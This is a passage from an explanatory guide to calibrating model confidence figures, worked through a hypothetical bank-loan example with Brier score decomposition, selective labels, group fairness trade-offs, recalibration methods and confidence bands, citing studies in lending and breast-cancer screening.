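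Brier score = Σ*w*(*c* − *r*)² − Σ*w*(*r* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*).

For the loans, rounded to three places, this gives

0.200 = 0.013 − 0.015 + 0.202.

The 0.013 is miscalibration, the squared gap between stated and true frequencies. It is the most the bank could improve its score by correcting the stated probabilities without changing how the model groups the loans. The 0.015 is resolution, which measures discrimination by how far the rows' repayment shares spread around the overall 72%. It would be zero if every row had the same repayment share. The 0.202 is uncertainty, which depends only on the share of borrowers who repaid and equals the score from predicting 72% for every loan.

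The table compares three sets of figures on the same loans, along with what the bank would earn by approving every loan above 0.75.

| Figures | ECE | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score | Bank's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.11 | 0.0130 | 0.0146 | 0.2000 | +100 |
| Corrected to each row's true share | 0 | 0 | 0.0146 | 0.1870 | +160 |
| 72% for every loan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2016 | 0 |

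The Brier score separates the last two rows, which ECE can't do. The raw model's Brier score is only 0.0016 better than the constant forecast's, so its overconfidence cancels most of the value of its information. But the Brier score doesn't reflect the bank's stakes. The raw figures and the constant forecast have almost the same score, yet one earns 100 units and the other nothing, so a reviewer should also calculate the result at the actual break-even point.

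The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probability. Saying 72% about a borrower whose true chance is 85% adds 0.13² = 0.0169 to the expected penalty, so a developer can't improve the average score by making the model misreport its confidence. The RLCR reward described earlier relies on the same property.

A developer can still get a better Brier score by choosing easier cases. If 95% of borrowers repay, forecasting a 95% chance of repayment for every borrower scores 0.0475, far better than any row of the table, even though this forecast doesn't distinguish between borrowers. For this reason, *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) compares the parts of the score only within one dataset.

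*Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) shows that calibration error can be misleading on its own. An earlier study of image classifiers had compared correction methods using only a version of ECE and picked one as the best. Resin reanalyzed the same predictions with the Brier decomposition. On a ten-category task, that method cut miscalibration to about a seventh, but the Brier score more than doubled and accuracy fell from 95% to 89%. On a 100-category task, accuracy fell from 78% to 48%. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of correction methods, accordingly ranks them by Brier score and keeps ECE as a diagnostic.

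The three-part split is exact when the model gives a few distinct figures, as with the loans. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that if a reviewer has to bin continuous figures first, the split describes the score of the binned figures, which is not quite the score of the originals. The data-driven bins of Dimitriadis and colleagues avoid this discrepancy.

### The loans nobody made

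The bank granted all 1,000 loans in the example, and nobody knows whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) named this problem. Past decisions determine which cases have outcomes, so those cases aren't a random sample.

In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls consulting for a company that made small loans, where only some of a model's recommendations could be checked. If the loan officers had approved a loan that the model would have refused, D'Amour could see from the repayment records whether the borrower had defaulted. There were no repayment records for applicants the officers had refused, so D'Amour could not check whether the model would have been right to approve them.

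Suppose the bank's officers had refused another 100 applicants whom the model also rated at 0.85. Of the 300 who got loans, 210 repaid. If none of the refused applicants would have repaid, the true repayment rate for all 400 is 210/400 = 52.5%, and if all of them would have, it is 310/400 = 77.5%. The bank can't narrow this range from its records, and the range includes the 0.75 break-even point. The refused applicants were probably worse risks than the approved ones, since the officers may have refused them for reasons not captured in the model's data. *Hidden Tails* (2026) works out similar ranges for the risk of extreme losses.

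The bias can be severe. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) simulated a lender that tested its model only on borrowers it had already accepted. The test put the default rate among applicants the model chose at about 1.4%, but the rate was 21% when they applied the model to a representative set of applicants. They also had data from a real lender that had approved some loans at random, which let them measure the model's performance on ordinary applicants. For that lender, testing on accepted loans alone misjudged the Brier score by about 0.03, twice the resolution of the bank's model in the example.

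Kozodoi and colleagues reduced that error to 0.007 by including the refused applicants. They randomly assigned each one an outcome based on a prior estimate of the chance of default, calculated the score, and averaged it over many repetitions. In their simulations, even a poor prior, such as the score from an existing model, gave better results than leaving those applicants out.

Approving applicants at random gives direct evidence but costs money. In the example, lending to 100 applicants who each have a 50% chance of repaying would lose the bank 100 units on average. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses differences between decision-makers as a cheaper source of evidence, since a lenient officer's files contain outcomes for applicants whom a strict colleague would have refused.

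Hospitals have the same problem when treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery can be observed. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) separates patients whose outcomes are certain from those whose outcomes are not. For the second group, it compares the model's predictions with experts' guesses about what would have happened. Those guesses can be wrong, so results for the two groups should be reported separately.

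### Calibration within groups

Even when every outcome is known, a confidence label can be correct on average but wrong in opposite directions for two groups. Suppose the bank corrects its top figure from 0.95 to 0.85, which matches the 340 repayments from 400 loans. Half of those borrowers are salaried, and 192 of the 200 repaid, or 96%. The other half are self-employed, and 148 of the 200 repaid, or 74%. The label is 11 points too low for the salaried borrowers and 11 points too high for the self-employed, but the ECE for the row is zero. The self-employed repayment rate is also just below the break-even point, so the officer would lose money by relying on the label to lend to them.

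*Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) notes that flexible models often have lower average error than a simple linear model without having smaller errors within subgroups. A reviewer should therefore compute the reliability diagram and ECE separately for each group that matters. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) reports the ECE of the worst group, but this figure can mislead when groups are small. With 20 groups of 25 loans each and a true repayment rate of 85% in every group, the observed rate in the worst group would typically differ from 85% by about 15 points through chance alone. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for correcting confidence figures by group that doesn't need a list of protected groups and is already part of hundreds of models in use at Meta.

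Calibration within groups can conflict with another common idea of fairness, that errors should be equally frequent in each group. In the following hypothetical example, the model is perfectly calibrated in both groups, and the bank knows what every applicant would do.

| Group | Confidence | Applicants | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 300 | 270 | 30 |
| A | 0.50 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
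| B | 0.90 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| B | 0.50 | 300 | 150 | 150 |

The base rate, the share of applicants who would repay, is 80% in group A and 60% in group B. The bank approves everyone at 0.90 and refuses everyone at 0.50. In group A, 270 of the 320 people who would repay get a loan, or 84%. In group B, 90 of 240 do, or 38%. An applicant who would repay is much more likely to be refused in group B, although the label means the same thing in both groups. To bring group B up to 84%, the bank would have to approve about 225 of its applicants at 0.50 and lose an average of 1 unit on each. It would then approve 77% of the people in group B who would default, compared with 38% in group A.

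Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove that calibration within groups almost always conflicts with a generalized form of equal error rates. For loan applicants, their three conditions are that scores are calibrated within each group, that people who would repay have the same average score in both groups, and that people who would default also have the same average score in both groups. The second and third conditions generalize equal error rates. All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or both groups have the same base rate.

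The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let *x* be the average score of people who would repay and *y* the average score of people who would default, the same in both groups. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate *b*, so

*b* = *bx* + (1 − *b*)*y*, which gives *b*(1 − *x*) = (1 − *b*)*y*.

If *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, prediction is perfect and the equation holds for any *b*. Otherwise, only one value of *b* satisfies the equation for a given *x* and *y*, so both groups must have the same base rate. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that even approximately satisfying the conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

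The conflict was behind the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Critics showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as higher-risk more often than white ones. Others replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both. The theorem explains how both claims could be true. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes work that can satisfy both sides under certain conditions, by requiring calibration of the scores and equal error rates only of the final decisions.

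Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend one condition over another. For a confidence label, though, there is a strong case for calibration within groups, because without it the same label means different things for applicants in different groups. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) adds that decisions based on a score without this calibration are systematically less justified for one group. Error rates depend on the decision rule as well as the label, so the bank should measure them separately, and good calibration doesn't resolve a complaint about them.

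### When to measure again

A calibration result applies to one model and one population, and both can change after release. Suppose next year's 1,000 loans fall into the four rows in the reverse proportions, with 100 at 0.95 and 400 at 0.55, while each row's repayment rate stays the same. The raw model's ECE would fall from 11 points to 9, although it would be no better calibrated in any row. The constant 72% prediction, perfectly calibrated a year earlier, would be 11.5 points too high because only 60.5% of borrowers would repay. The corrected figures for each row would still be right, but they would become wrong if, for example, job losses made borrowers in every row less likely to repay.

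The bank can detect a change in the mix at once by counting applications at each confidence value, but it must wait for outcomes to detect a change within a row. For a three-year loan, that may take three years. Defaults show up sooner than full repayments, so the bank should compare loans of the same age, including those still being repaid. The model can also change the population it scores. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies settings such as lending, where applicants respond to the model in use and outcomes appear only for accepted applicants.

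A new model needs a new test even if its provider keeps the old product name. Dai and Wang's six models had average ECEs ranging from 8 to 17 points on the same questions with the same prompt. A change of prompt can matter too, as it did in the experiment that presented answers as the user's own. D'Amour notes that an AI system can be run on past cases that people have already decided. The bank can therefore test a new model or prompt on the same 1,000 loans before release, without waiting for new outcomes, provided that the loans weren't in the model's training data.

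The bank should therefore repeat the measurement before any change to the model, the prompt or how it asks for confidence, and again when it starts lending to new kinds of applicants or changes its approval rule. It should also check regularly as outcomes come in, though sampling error limits how often this is worthwhile. If the true repayment rate is 85%, the 90% band is about 6 points either way with 100 loans and 3 points with 400, so a batch of 100 can't reliably reveal a fall to 80%. With four rows, about one check in three will put at least one row's observed rate outside its band by chance. A small gap is a reason to check the next batch, but if a large gap takes a row below the break-even point, that is a reason to withdraw its label immediately.

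## Correcting the figure with past results

Recalibration replaces the raw figure with a corrected one, using a rule fitted to past cases with known outcomes. For the bank's model, the rule should turn 0.85 into about 0.70. The rule needs only the model's output, so a bank can correct a model it cannot retrain or inspect.

### The procedure

The bank first freezes everything that affects the confidence figure: the model version, the prompt and the method used to obtain the figure. It then sets aside a calibration set of past cases with known outcomes that the developers did not use in training. A model is usually right more often on cases it was trained on, so a correction fitted to those cases would be too weak. The bank fits the correction to the calibration set and then tests it on further cases not used in training or fitting.

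When cases are few, holding back a separate test set leaves fewer for fitting the correction. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, instead use cross-fitting, in which they split the cases into five parts, fit the correction on four, apply it to the fifth, and repeat until every case has a corrected figure from a rule fitted without it. But random parts of one dataset resemble each other more closely than next year's applicants will resemble this year's, so they advise testing any correction that will be used in practice on cases collected later. For the bank, that means fitting on older loans and testing on newer ones. Both sets contain only loans that the bank made, so the correction may be wrong for the kind of applicant its officers refuse.

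### Five kinds of correction

Temperature scaling is the simplest. Guo and colleagues proposed it in the 2017 paper that found modern networks overconfident. It converts a probability *p* to log-odds, divides by a number *T* called the temperature, and converts the result back:

corrected log-odds = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) / *T*.

A temperature above 1 moves every figure towards 0.5, and one below 1 does the opposite. With more than two possible answers, the software divides all the scores by *T* before applying softmax, so the top answer stays the same. To fit *T*, the software searches for the value that gives the lowest log-loss, the average of the −log penalty described earlier for training networks.

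For the 1,000 loans, the best temperature is about 1.8.

| Raw confidence | Log-odds | Divided by 1.8 | Corrected confidence | Share repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 1.64 | 0.84 | 85% |
| 0.85 | 1.73 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 70% |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 60% |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 50% |

The expected calibration error (ECE) falls from 0.11 to about 0.02, and the Brier score falls from 0.200 to 0.187. The loans in the second row now have a figure of 0.72, below the break-even probability of 0.75, so an officer who follows the corrected figures refuses them. The bank then earns 160 instead of 100.

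Temperature scaling needs few cases because it estimates only one number, but it can't move a figure across 0.5. If only 40% of the borrowers at 0.55 had repaid, no temperature would have brought that figure below 0.5. It also works poorly for language models that often state 100%, because the log-odds of 100% are infinite and the developer has to cap the stated figure below 100%. Suppose a model is right on 79% of the questions where it states 100%. If the cap is 0.99, a temperature of about 3.5 brings those figures down to 79%, but if the cap is 0.9999, it takes a temperature of about 7. For the same model, a stated 80% would then become 60% with the lower cap and 55% with the higher one.

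Platt scaling adds a shift:

corrected log-odds = *a* × log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + *b*.

On the loans, the best fit is *a* = 0.63 and *b* = −0.16, which gives 0.84, 0.72, 0.59 and 0.49. The shift lets the last figure drop below 0.5, and the ECE on these loans is about 0.01. Platt scaling needs somewhat more cases than a temperature, and it fails when the true relationship doesn't follow this curve. The fitting can also go badly wrong when nearly all the raw figures are close to 1. In one small group of cases, Khan and Misri's basic version of the fitting program gave *a* a magnitude near 80,000, so they limited the size of each step.

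Beta calibration uses three numbers:

corrected log-odds = *a* × log *p* − *b* × log(1 − *p*) + *c*.

If *a* equals *b*, this is Platt scaling. Letting them differ allows a separate adjustment at each end of the scale, since log(1 − *p*) changes quickly near 1 and log *p* changes quickly near 0. This helps when a model is overconfident in its high figures but accurate in its low ones. However, the adjustment at each end then depends mostly on the cases near it, which may be few. Like the simpler formulas, this one gives a smooth curve, so it can't match a sudden jump in the true frequencies.

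Histogram binning sorts the calibration cases into bins by raw confidence and replaces each figure with the share of right answers in its bin, without assuming a formula. Each bin needs enough cases to estimate that share, and all the cases in a bin get the same figure. If the bank used two bins, above and below 0.80, the upper one would hold 700 loans with 550 repayments and get a corrected figure of 79%. That figure would be perfectly calibrated on these loans, but it is above the break-even probability, so the officer would approve all 700 and the bank would earn 100 again.

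Isotonic regression chooses its bins from the data, using the merging procedure already described for reliability diagrams, and then uses the share of right answers in each bin as the corrected figure. It is weak on small samples, because a bin at either end can contain only right or only wrong answers and so get a figure of exactly 1 or 0. Khan and Misri found that every figure it produced for one group of 25 cases was 0 or 1. They suggest limiting the output to between 0.02 and 0.98, or using a temperature for such groups.

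### Why the fitting data flatter a correction

The ECE of 0.02 comes from the same 1,000 loans used to fit the temperature. Some of the defaults among them were bad luck that next year's borrowers won't repeat, but fitting the temperature to those defaults still lowered the ECE on these loans. More flexible corrections lower it further in the same way. Binning with a separate bin for each raw value always gives an ECE of zero on the data used to fit it, however few cases there are.

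The next table gives the average ECE, in percentage points, that the bank could expect on 1,000 new loans if the true repayment rates were exactly those in the original table.

| Correction | On the 1,000 loans used for fitting | On new loans | On new loans, if fitted to only 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Temperature scaling | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| One bin per raw value | 0 | 3.0 | 4.8 |

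Binning looks clearly better on the data used for fitting, but the two methods perform almost equally on new loans, and binning is worse with a smaller calibration set. Much of the remaining error is chance variation in the new loans.

A small calibration set can also change decisions. A temperature fitted on 250 loans would fall below 1.58 about 15% of the time, which would leave the 0.85 loans above the break-even point.

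Khan and Misri's data show the same pattern. They averaged the ECE over four question types. With isotonic regression, it rose from zero on the cases used for fitting to 7.4 points on held-out cases, while with temperature scaling it rose only from 7.4 to 7.8.

### What the large comparisons found

Berta and colleagues compared dozens of corrections in CalArena, their May 2026 benchmark. It covers nearly 2,000 experiments, each pairing one model with one dataset. Most of the models are tabular models, which predict from rows of data such as loan applications, and the rest classify images. The benchmark fits each correction on one set of predictions and tests it on another.

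The main measure is post-hoc improvement, the Brier score before correction minus the Brier score after it. For the loans this would be 0.2000 − 0.1874 = 0.0126, though only on the data used to fit the correction. Since no correction of this kind can improve a model's discrimination, any gain must come from better calibration. If a correction removes useful distinctions, as the two wide bins did, that loss reduces the measured improvement.

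The three best corrections for yes-or-no predictions, on average, were beta calibration, Platt scaling applied to log-odds, and quadratic scaling, which adds a squared term to Platt's formula. All three are smooth logistic curves. The table shows the average improvement in Brier score and the average reduction in ECE, both multiplied by 100. "Classical" models include logistic regression and decision-tree methods.

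| Correction | Classical tabular, Brier | Classical tabular, ECE | Vision, Brier | Vision, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic scaling | 0.36 | 0.92 | 3.21 | 2.85 |
| Beta calibration | 0.34 | 0.97 | 3.17 | 3.25 |
| Platt scaling on log-odds | 0.30 | 0.75 | 3.39 | 2.77 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.24 | 0.67 | 2.81 | 2.24 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.23 | 1.81 | 3.02 | 2.87 |
| Binning, equal numbers per bin | −0.44 | 2.44 | 2.60 | 2.44 |

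On classical tabular models, a developer choosing a correction by ECE alone would have picked equal-number binning, which reduced ECE the most but had the worst effect on the Brier score. It also worsened the Brier score by 0.0030 on newer tabular models, but it helped on images, where the raw figures were much further off.

The gains on tabular data were small. The best average gain for classical models was 0.0036, with a margin of error of 0.0039, so there may be no gain. In head-to-head comparisons, leaving the figures uncorrected beat about half of the corrections on those models and fewer than one in five on the vision models. The yes-or-no vision results come from only 13 experiments, but 20 further experiments with several categories also showed large gains, up to 0.052. The exception was ImageNet, a test with 1,000 categories of image, where the best gain was 0.004.

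Flexible methods are riskier when there are several categories. Matrix scaling adjusts each category's score using the scores of all the others, which for 100 categories means estimating 10,100 numbers. It worsened the Brier score on the vision tasks by 0.10 on average. Structured matrix scaling, a version that penalizes large adjustments, had the best results on those tasks. Berta, Holzmüller and their coauthors had themselves proposed both this method and quadratic scaling, but they have published the benchmark's data and code, so others can check the ranking. Beta calibration and Platt scaling, which are much older, finished close behind quadratic scaling.

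*Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) tested five corrections on 21 kinds of tabular model. Beta calibration also did well here, reducing log-loss by 13.7% on average and improving it in 67% of cases. Venn–Abers prediction had the largest average reduction, 14.2%. It fits isotonic regression twice for each new case, once as if the borrower had repaid and once as if the borrower had defaulted, and combines the two results. In CalArena, however, Venn–Abers barely improved on uncorrected tabular models.

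In Manokhin and Grønhaug's tests, Platt scaling did much worse than in CalArena, improving log-loss only half the time. The formula may be part of the reason. They describe fitting the curve to the model's score and point to scikit-learn, a standard software package. Berta and colleagues also tested scikit-learn's version, which gained 0.0005 on newer tabular models when applied to probabilities, compared with 0.0025 for the version that uses log-odds. Anyone using a packaged version of Platt scaling should check which formula it uses.

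The two studies also tested different things. Berta and colleagues corrected finished models. Manokhin and Grønhaug took the calibration set out of the training data, so each corrected model had learned from fewer cases than the uncorrected one, and their results combine the effects of the correction and the smaller training set. In their study, three of the strongest models (TabICL, CatBoost and the explainable boosting machine) ranked better on log-loss without correction. A bank with past loans to spare is in the position that CalArena studied. A bank that would have to give up training data for the correction should compare the corrected model with an uncorrected one trained on everything.

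Neither study included language models. These models' stated percentages often fall on a few values, so the preference for smooth curves may not apply to them.

### Separate corrections for different types of case

A single correction can make calibration worse when a model is overconfident on some types of case and underconfident on others. Khan and Misri found this in Laya, a model that reads a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. They tested it on 1,065 questions, such as which department should handle a customer's message. The last column gives the best temperature for each type, applied on top of the model's built-in correction.

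| Type of question | Questions | Average confidence | Right | Best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of 3–5 options | 681 | 63% | 69% | 0.75 |
| Choice of 11 or more options | 270 | 95% | 72% | 4.20 |
| Score on a scale of 3–5 levels | 89 | 67% | 58% | 1.03 |
| Yes or no | 25 | 84% | 96% | 0.47 |

Across all questions, the ECE was only 7.3 points because errors in opposite directions canceled out. The best single temperature, 2.43, raised it to 17.3 points because it flattened the figures for the shorter lists, which needed sharpening. Separate temperatures lowered it to 3.9 points on held-out questions.

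The model's built-in correction caused part of the problem. For long lists, its settings set the temperature to about 0.1, which would have made the figures far more extreme. The software limited it to 0.5, but even that raised figures that were already too high. The best temperature of 4.20 is also uncertain, because the researchers had only probabilities rounded to four decimal places, many of them zero. Depending on the tiny number they substituted for zero, the result was 2.25, 2.84 or 4.20. A developer should therefore save the unrounded scores and check what correction the model already applies.

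The separate temperatures did less well on unfamiliar material. The questions came from seven sets, and Khan and Misri also fitted the temperatures on six sets and tested them on the seventh. The average ECE across the four types fell from 14.3 points before correction to 9.9, compared with 7.3 when they split the questions at random. The ECE rose on two of the seven sets. A language model wrote and labeled all the questions, so a "right" answer is one that matches that model's label. These temperatures are of no use elsewhere, but any developer can repeat the procedure.

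Dividing the cases by type leaves fewer for calibrating each one. To cut the average ECE by about a third, temperature scaling needed 10 questions per type, Platt scaling 20, histogram binning 40 and isotonic regression 80. With 320 per type, Platt scaling had the lowest average ECE, at 4.6 points compared with 7.8 for temperature scaling. For the 25 yes-or-no questions, the plausible range for the temperature ran from 0.20, the lowest value the search allowed, to 0.88. Their ECE of 15 points was not evidence of miscalibration, because a perfectly calibrated model could have an ECE of up to 20 points by chance on so few questions.

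Calibration can still differ within a group. Among the questions with short lists, Laya was 22 points underconfident in Japanese and 15 points overconfident in Arabic. Dividing the group further can correct such differences, but each division leaves fewer cases to fit, and some of the differences it corrects will be due to chance.

In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 14 open language models fix bugs, repair security flaws and revise code in response to reviewers' comments. A clustering program found the types by grouping similar cases, with the minimum group size set between 50 and 150, and the researchers fitted a separate Platt curve to each group. Cases that belonged to no group either received the common correction or kept their raw figure.

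For bug fixes, the separate curves usually cut the ECE by only a few points. The gains were larger for reviewers' comments, which are more varied. When the researchers counted any revision that brought the code closer to the intended version as right, one model's ECE fell from 24 points to 8. Some results got worse. For example, a small model's ECE rose from 6 points to 10 when only exact matches counted. Lin and colleagues report results for the cluster settings that scored best on the calibration measures, which probably makes the gains look larger than they would be on new cases.

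The bank could start with one correction for all loans and use a separate one for a type of loan only if that lowers the Brier score on held-out cases. Types with too few loans would keep the common correction.

### What a correction cannot add

All these corrections give borrowers with the same raw figure the same corrected figure, so they can't pick out the borrowers at 0.85 who will default. At best they keep the model's discrimination at 66%. Binning can reduce it, and with the two wide bins it would fall to 61%.

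Confidently wrong answers remain hard to find after correction. Laya gave a confidence of at least 99% on 184 of the questions with long lists, and 82% of those answers were right. Correction lowered their average confidence to 83%, close to the group's actual accuracy, but it lowered the confidence of right answers as well as wrong ones.

A fitted curve cannot add information to the raw figure, so if the figure carries almost none, the curve gives nearly every case the overall success rate. Lin and colleagues found this when they used the average probability of the words and symbols in a piece of code as the confidence figure. For security repairs judged by an automatic checker, Platt scaling put all the cases within a single ten-point range for 11 of the 14 models. When they instead used the lowest probability of any single word or symbol, this happened for only two models.

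A signal can still be useful after a collapse like this. For revisions based on reviewers' comments, the average probability was among the best measures at ranking right answers above wrong ones, yet it collapsed for nine models when exact matches were the standard. Its values were so close together that only a very steep curve could have separated them, and the fitting program penalized steep curves. A developer should check how well the raw figures rank the cases before discarding them.

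Correcting the figure separately for each type of answer can improve the ranking across types, because it uses information the raw figure left out. In Khan and Misri's test, answers kept their order within each type but changed places with answers of other types. The error rate among the most confident answers, averaged over every possible number of answers to accept, fell from 18.2% to 13.7%.

The bank could gain in the same way from the 400 loans in its top row, where 96% of the salaried borrowers and 74% of the self-employed repaid. With separate corrections for the two groups, an officer would approve only the 200 salaried applicants, and the bank would earn 168 instead of 160. But with only 200 self-employed borrowers, the observed rate could easily be 5 points too high or too low, so the bank can't yet tell whether their true repayment rate is below the break-even point.

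## Dividing corrected confidence into low, medium and high

A loan officer given a corrected figure of 72% still has to work out what to do. With bands, someone decides in advance which probabilities count as low, medium or high and what should follow from each. Google PAIR asks what a user should do differently when a system is 87% certain rather than 85.8%. If the user should do the same thing in both cases, the extra precision cannot help and may confuse them.

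Bands hide the differences between the cases within them. In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) point out that two patients with almost the same risk can fall on either side of a cut-off and get different treatment. They accept bands in emergency medicine, where nobody has time to deliberate, but prefer the estimated risk when a doctor and patient are deciding together.

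Suppose the bank's low band contains the 200 loans corrected to 60% and the 100 corrected to 50%. A government guarantee then cuts the cost of a default from 3 units to 1.2, which lowers the break-even probability to 1.2/2.2 ≈ 0.55. An officer who sees only "low" can approve all 300 loans and earn 14 units, or refuse them all and earn nothing. An officer who sees the corrected figures can approve only the 200 loans at 60% and earn 24 units. The bank should therefore make the corrected figure available to anyone who reads the label.

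### Correct first, then divide

The bank chooses 0.75 and 0.65 as its cut-offs. If it applied them to the raw figures, the high band would include the 300 loss-making loans at a raw 0.85, the mistake that cost the bank 60 units earlier. Khan and Misri measured the same effect on their 1,065 questions. With a cut-off of 0.9 on the raw figures, the model answered 34% of the questions and got 16.0% of those wrong. With the same cut-off on the corrected figures, it answered 29% and got 5.8% of those wrong.

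The bank could instead keep the raw figures and move the cut-off to 0.90, which would select the same 400 loans. But it would have to find new cut-offs from data whenever the model or the stakes changed. Wynants and colleagues note that if a model isn't perfectly calibrated, the best cut-off depends on how common the outcome is and on the model's error rates at each possible cut-off, as well as on the costs. If the bank corrects the figures, it needs a new correction for a new model but can keep the 0.75 cut-off, and it can adjust that cut-off for new stakes without new data.

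### Cut-offs from the costs of error

The break-even probability is the obvious cut-off because the better action changes there. Wynants and colleagues use a slightly fuller formula that also counts harm when the decision is right. They estimate that severe illness or death follows in 95% of ovarian cancers that a model misses and 15% of those it catches, and that 5% of women with a benign tumor suffer serious complications from unnecessary surgery. Catching a cancer therefore lowers the risk of severe illness or death by 95 − 15 = 80 percentage points, and the cut-off is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%.

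In the study's data, a 31% cut-off gave the fewest mistakes, but choosing it treats a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation as equally bad. By its figures, about 10.5 of every 100 women would suffer severe harm with the 31% cut-off, compared with 8.0 with a 6% cut-off.

A reviewer can also run the calculation backwards to work out the trade-off behind someone else's cut-off. *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* does this for a suggested 7.5% threshold for prescribing statins, which implies that missing a patient who needs treatment is about 12 times as bad as treating one who doesn't. Likewise, a bank that approves loans only when the probability of repayment is above 0.90 is assuming that a default costs nine times what a repaid loan earns.

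One cut-off separates two actions, so three bands need a third action. Suppose the bank can give an application a full review, which means checking payslips and calling the employer. A review costs 0.31 units, and after it officers approve 80% of the applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would default. The average result is

0.8*p* − 3 × 0.2(1 − *p*) − 0.31 = 1.4*p* − 0.91,

which is above zero when *p* is above 0.65. That gives the lower cut-off.

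| Band | Corrected probability | Loans | Share repaid | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.75 or more | 400 | 85% | Approve, unless the officer knows something that the model doesn't | +160 |
| Medium | 0.65 to 0.75 | 300 | 70% | Full review | +21 |
| Low | Below 0.65 | 300 | 57% | Refuse | 0 |

Approving the whole medium band without a review would lose 60 units, and reviewing the low band would lose 35. Strictly, the upper cut-off should be about 0.80, because reviewing a loan is better than approving it immediately up to that point. But 0.75 is easier to explain and gives the same bands, since no loan in the example lies between 0.70 and 0.85. More than half of the borrowers in the low band repaid, so "low" doesn't mean that the applicant will default.

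Google PAIR advises designers to tell users what to do under each confidence category. Specifying these actions also shows whether a system needs all its categories. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes MASAI, a Swedish screening trial in which one radiologist read the examinations that the software rated low or intermediate risk, and two read those it rated high risk. Two categories would have been enough to assign the readers, since low-risk and intermediate-risk examinations were each read by one radiologist.

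### Cut-offs from a promised accuracy

A builder can instead promise that, say, at least 75% of recommendations in the high band will be right, and then choose the lowest cut-off that would have met this target on past cases. For the bank, this puts the top two rows in the high band, since borrowers repaid 79% of those loans and adding the third row would lower the share to 74%. This meets the target, but the bank earns only 100 units, as it did with the two wide bins described earlier.

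The promised accuracy is an average over the band, but the officer decides on one application at a time. Such a promise makes more sense when the goal is to limit the total number of errors, as when a company sends automatic answers and will tolerate one mistake in ten.

Even then, the cut-offs can fail to keep errors within the intended limit on new cases. Khan and Misri chose cut-offs that kept errors to 10% on four-fifths of their questions, then tested them on the rest. They repeated this for ten random splits of the data.

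| Cut-off | Questions answered | Wrong answers among them | Divisions in which errors stayed within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for all, uncorrected figures | 6.9% | 13.0% | 0 of 10 |
| One for all, corrected figures | 46.3% | 10.5% | 0 of 10 |
| One per type of question, uncorrected figures | 45.4% | 10.3% | 4 of 10 |

Correcting the figures and using a separate cut-off for each type of question each let the model answer far more questions. The small overshoot in the last two rows is to be expected, because the rule takes the lowest cut-off that worked on the past cases, and the model often did well at that cut-off partly by chance. A builder who wants to stay within the promised error rate should therefore leave a margin. Error rates also differed between question types, which the average doesn't show. With one cut-off on corrected figures, 15% of the accepted answers to questions with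 long lists of options were wrong.

### Cut-offs from equal shares

The easiest method is to rank the cases and call the top third high, the middle third medium and the bottom third low. With ties broken at random, the bank's high, medium and low bands have repayment rates of about 85%, 73% and 58%, which look reasonable. But the method guarantees only the size of each band. If next year's loans came in the reverse proportions, as in the earlier example, the top third would have a repayment rate of about 73.5%. The officer would still see "high" on those loans, although approving them would lose money on average. With a fixed cut-off of 0.75, the high band would shrink to 100 loans and its repayment rate would stay at 85%.

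Breast screening provides a real example of bands that each hold a roughly fixed share of cases. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the commercial program Transpara on 117,709 Norwegian examinations. Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10, and each score covered about a tenth of the examinations. The table shows results for the newer of the two versions they tested and counts cancers found at screening or in the following two years.

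| Risk band | Score | Examinations | Cancers | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1–7 | 80,483 | 77 | 0.1% |
| Intermediate | 8–9 | 24,621 | 82 | 0.3% |
| High | 10 | 12,605 | 778 | 6.2% |

The high band contains 83% of the cancers, so it is a good guide to which examinations should get a second reader. But about 15 of every 16 women in it had no cancer. "High" means high compared with other women, and a patient would be wrong to read it as "probably cancer".

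A clinic that monitors only the size of the high band can also miss the effects of a model change. Between the two versions, the share of examinations with a score of 10 rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%, but of the 737 cancers found at screening, 58 moved into the high band and 11 moved out of it.

### How many cases a band needs

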